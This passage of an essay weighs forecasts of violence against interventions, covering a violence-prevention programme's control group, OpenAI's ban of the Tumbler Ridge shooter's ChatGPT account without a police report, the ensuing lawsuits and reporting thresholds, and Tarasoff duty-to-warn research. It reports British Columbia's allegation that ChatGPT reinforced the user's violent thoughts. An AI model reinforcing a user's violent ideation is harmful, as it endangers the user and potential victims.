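If READI did prevent shootings, it also made its own forecasts look too pessimistic. Suppose a city has 1,000 men who each have a 20% chance of shooting someone, and a programme that halves that chance. If the city helps all of them, about 100 will shoot someone instead of 200. An auditor who compares the forecasts with the records will find that the predicted rate was double the actual one. The city might then conclude that the men were never very dangerous and close the programme. Retraining the model on the new records would cause the same problem as it did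 with bail, because the forecast would drop to 10% and the men might no longer qualify for help.

A control group prevents this mistake. If the city withholds the offer from 100 of the men, chosen at random, about 20 of them will shoot someone, which confirms the forecast. The rate among the rest will be 10%, which shows that the help works. The model's designers can also retrain it only on the men who weren't offered help, so that it keeps forecasting what happens without help.

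About ten more of the 100 men in the control group become shooters than if they had been offered help. While the city has fewer places than candidates, keeping a control group causes no extra shootings, because some men would miss out anyway and a lottery is a fair way to choose them. Once there is room for everyone, the city has to decide whether knowing that its forecasts are still right is worth the extra shootings.

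Even a perfect trial would not show whether the help had harmed some of the men. If 20% of the men without help shot someone and 10% of those with it did, the programme could have stopped ten men in every hundred and harmed nobody, or stopped fourteen and driven four others to shoot someone. If the summer camps were to blame in Massachusetts, something like the second pattern may have occurred there, with some boys helped by their counsellor and others harmed by the company they met at camp.

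A further complication is that the men in a gun violence trial may know one another. Suppose a man in the programme would have shot a man in the control group but is at work that day. The control group then has one fewer shooting because of the programme. Its figures will understate both the danger the men were in at the start and the programme's benefit.

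## Flagged by a chatbot company: the Tumbler Ridge shooting

READI's outreach workers knew the men they referred, and the programme could offer those men a job. A company that runs a chatbot usually knows its users only through what they type, and it has fewer ways to respond to alarming messages. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because of messages about violence, but it did not tell the police. Eight months later, according to the police, she killed eight people and then herself.

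### From the flag to the attack

Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the messages, and about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and urged company leaders to alert the Canadian authorities, according to 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the same investigation.

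The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI said it referred users to the police only if it saw an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and that it had found no credible or imminent planning. The company banned the account instead. Van Rootselaar got around the ban, and OpenAI says it discovered this only after the attack.

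On 10 February 2026 she shot her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at her former school. She died at the school, so no criminal court will test the police's account. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting.

One of the two parts of OpenAI's threshold was imminence. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the company may well have been right in June 2025 that nothing was imminent. But "imminent" is vague. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) reports that commentators on a similar rule for therapists have taken it to mean anything from a few days to several months. Requiring imminence makes some sense, since forecasts for the next few days are more reliable than long-range ones. The drawback is that a company can correctly judge that someone will not attack this week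 and then never assess that person again.

It is harder to say whether the danger was credible. According to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026), OpenAI would not give the conversations to the provincial government. The RCMP has them, but the public can't check whether a careful reader in June 2025 would have seen a plan, a fantasy or fiction.

### What the lawsuits allege

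Victims' families filed the first seven lawsuits. At the start of September, staff and pupils from the school filed another 30 in the same Californian federal court (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). The new plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked a recommendation to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Lehane had no part in the original decision and that concern for the company's image had not outweighed safety (Dnews, *OpenAI*). On 18 September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

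British Columbia filed its own suit three days later. The province wants OpenAI to help pay for a new school and to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence. Its complaint, described in Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, accuses the company of "aiding and abetting a mass shooting" and alleges that ChatGPT reinforced Van Rootselaar's violent thoughts. It also criticises the published guidelines in which OpenAI told ChatGPT to assume that users meant well. No court had ruled on these allegations by late September.

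If the province is right, OpenAI helped to cause the danger that its staff later had to assess. The postal inspectors in Jacobson's case were in a similar position, although they were trying to find out whether he would offend and OpenAI was not. This makes the baseline forecast ambiguous, because "left her alone" could mean that OpenAI had not banned Van Rootselaar or that ChatGPT had never answered her. A person might be dangerous in the first case but harmless in the second.

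The Supreme Court dealt with this problem by looking for evidence that Jacobson was already disposed to commit the crime before the government's first letter. Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT might allow a similar check. If she was describing attacks from her first messages, the idea probably came from somewhere else, though ChatGPT could still have encouraged it. If her messages became more violent over time, the province's allegation would be more plausible, but people can also become more violent without encouragement. Castanet reports that she had created a simulation of a shopping mall massacre on the gaming platform Roblox, which suggests that ChatGPT wasn't the only place where she explored such ideas.

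The province also claims that a report to the police would have prevented the shooting. That is possible, but the police already knew her. Officers had visited her home several times because of concerns about her mental health and had temporarily removed guns. With a report, they would also have known about the violent scenarios. They might then have visited again or kept guns away from her, but the report might also have changed nothing. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, supports tougher regulation but warns against assuming that one report would certainly have stopped the attack.

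### Looser rules and an unknown number of referrals

On 26 February 2026 OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), wrote to the Canadian government that if the company discovered the same account today, it would refer it to the police. OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to attack someone without telling ChatGPT the target, the means or the time. Experts in mental health and behaviour now helped with difficult cases. According to the letter, this work had begun several months earlier. The claim that OpenAI would now refer the account is hard to test, because everyone who made it knew what Van Rootselaar had gone on to do.

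The AI minister, Evan Solomon, replied that he had not seen a detailed plan, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. A week later he asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether the RCMP should see it. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Solomon this work was already under way. In April, Altman publicly apologised for not alerting the police.

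O'Leary also promised openness about the company's reports to the police, but OpenAI's published figures do not include the number of users it referred to the police because they might attack someone. *Trust & transparency* lists 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, up from 309 in the previous six months. It also lists 126,597 reports that OpenAI itself made to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation.

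The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June. It would require companies to reduce the risk that their chatbots encourage violence, to interrupt certain conversations in a crisis and direct the user to human help, and to publish safety plans with evidence that they work. These duties mostly concern how a chatbot treats its users, and do not settle when its maker should call the police. The bill was still before Parliament in late September. CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* reports that officials expected the bill to take a year to pass and the new regulator to take another 18 months to set up.

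British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. The law professor Michael Geist opposes a lower threshold for reporting. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he argues that it would expose users to needless investigations and encourage companies to watch them more closely, and that the same reasoning would apply to emails and stored documents. In September he proposed a law that would instead make AI companies publish their rules for escalating such cases. Outsiders could then criticise the threshold before a disaster, though they would also need the number of referrals to know how a company applies it.

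### Why hindsight favours reporting

Geist accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban alone, but thinks people should judge OpenAI on whether it had a sound process and followed it. This is a reasonable standard because the cases that become public are a biased sample, as they were for the Albany newspaper that questioned the psychiatrists. A disaster can confirm a warning that a company ignored, but a report that leads the police to prevent an attack looks the same as one about a harmless person.

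Suppose a company flags 10,000 users a year for violent messages. Ten of them will attack someone unless the police intervene, and the police prevent half of the attacks they hear about in advance. The company's reviewers have some skill, so the 500 users who worry them most include six of the ten.

| Whom the company reports | Attacks prevented | Attacks despite a report | Attacks after an ignored flag | Harmless people reported |
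|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The 500 most worrying users | 3 | 3 | 4 | 494 |
| All 10,000 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 9,990 |

In the middle row, 497 of the reported users attack nobody, including the three whom the police stopped. The four attacks after an ignored flag could each lead to headlines and lawsuits like those about Tumbler Ridge. The company could avoid all such headlines by reporting everyone, but that would prevent only two more attacks and send the police to 9,496 more harmless people.

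Even those two are doubtful, because the police would have twenty times as many reports to check. If that cut their success rate from 50% to 30%, reporting everyone would prevent three attacks, the same number as reporting 500 people would.

The figures are invented. Real attacks may be rarer still, which would make the share of harmless people even higher, as low base rates did for the Baxstrom patients. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people discuss violence with ChatGPT for reasons that include fiction, history and politics. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it also considers the distress a needless police visit could cause users and their families. A family frightened by such a visit may complain, but it gets far less attention than a school shooting does.

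This doesn't show that OpenAI's old threshold was right. If the 500 most worrying users include six who would kill, many people would accept 494 unnecessary reports to save several lives. But nobody outside the company knows the real numbers, and we can't work them out from one case.

The review that Solomon requested would identify users whom OpenAI flagged and didn't report under the old rules but would report under the new ones. If police records showed how many of them had since attacked someone, that would be a rough test of the forecast without the effect of a report. But bans may have affected what these people did, and attacks could be too rare for one year of data to reveal much.

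### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

A reporting rule can also change what people are willing to say. American therapists have faced this problem since the Tarasoff case. Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, told his therapist that he wanted to get a gun and kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, but neither he nor the police warned her. Poddar broke off contact with the therapist, and two months later he killed Tarasoff.

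Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, this could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. Many other states then imposed similar duties, while some allowed therapists to break confidentiality but did not require it. The case counts against the view that calling the police is enough, because Poddar's therapist had done so.

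Critics of duties to warn predicted that patients would hide their violent thoughts or avoid treatment, and that therapists would turn away dangerous patients. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) found that mandatory duties to warn increased the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or about 5%.

An earlier version of the study, Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, describes the method. It compares changes in homicide rates from 1981 to 2003 between states that adopted a duty and those that didn't. Suppose the rate rises from 8.0 to 8.9 in a state that adopts a duty, and from 8.0 to 8.5 in a similar state that doesn't. The estimated effect is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The actual calculation also adjusts for lasting differences between states, national changes, a separate trend in each state, and factors such as unemployment and police spending.

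Some of the results fit the critics' prediction well. The increase was larger for killings in which the killer knew the victim, and a patient in therapy would be more likely to name someone they knew than a stranger. Laws that merely allowed warnings had no clear effect. Mandatory duties also didn't seem to affect car theft, larceny or robbery. If states had simply adopted these duties when crime was rising, those crimes might have increased too.

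There are several reasons to doubt the 5% figure:

- States did not adopt these duties at random. More than half of the mandatory ones date from 1985 to 1991, when crack cocaine was spreading, and Edwards acknowledges that good measures of crack use are scarce. A separate trend for each state can't fully capture an epidemic that rises and then falls.
- The effect seems very large. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the same were true in America, five extra homicides per hundred would mean that this group killed 50% more people. Edwards replies that the duty also affects people who avoid treatment altogether, so the relevant group is larger.
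- Researchers disagree about which states had a duty. Johnson and colleagues report that Edwards counted 33 states with a mandatory duty, while another review counted 27.
- The study has no data on what any patient told a therapist. In one survey it cites, 60% of therapists thought patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters, but therapists had a reason to exaggerate the harm done by a rule that exposed them to lawsuits.

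The lawsuits seldom succeeded. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* (Soulier, Maislen and Beck, 2010) examined 70 appeal cases from 1985 to 2006 and found only six verdicts against the defendants. Therapists may still have feared being sued, but the low success rate makes a large effect on homicide somewhat more surprising. Edwards's study is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but we can't reliably estimate the size of the danger from it.

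### Would people tell a chatbot less?

A duty to warn can increase violence only if it discourages something that was preventing violence. Suppose 100 patients would each attack someone without therapy, and therapy prevents 40 of the attacks if all the patients speak freely. Once therapists have to warn victims, half of the patients stop talking about violence, so therapy no longer helps them and all 50 attack someone. Therapy and warnings together prevent 30 of the 50 attacks by the others. The patients who still talk are less likely to attack than before, but the total number of attacks rises from 60 to 70.

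It is unclear whether talking to a chatbot prevents violence in the same way. If it prevents none, a reporting rule could do some good even if it silenced half of the dangerous users, because the police would hear about the other half. If ChatGPT reinforces violent thoughts, as British Columbia alleges, driving dangerous users away from it could even make people safer. But if it calms people down or persuades them to get help, the rule could do the kind of harm Edwards describes. The rule could also discourage people who would never hurt anyone from talking about their anger or despair.

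Users will react to the rule only if they know about it. Therapists often tell patients about the limits of confidentiality. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI has likewise said publicly that it may pass threats on to the police, and many more people have presumably learned this from the publicity about Tumbler Ridge. This awareness could make the company's forecasts less accurate, because the people planning violence most carefully would be the first to stop mentioning it to the chatbot, while people who were only venting or writing fiction might carry on.

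How a therapist gives a warning seems to matter too. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which therapists said that warnings they had first discussed with the patient improved the relationship or made no difference to it, while warnings given without discussion damaged it. But the therapists may have chosen to discuss warnings mainly with their more cooperative patients. A chatbot company could similarly tell a user that her messages are worrying and put her in touch with a person who can help. But if she is about to attack, this would also give her a chance to act before the police arrive.
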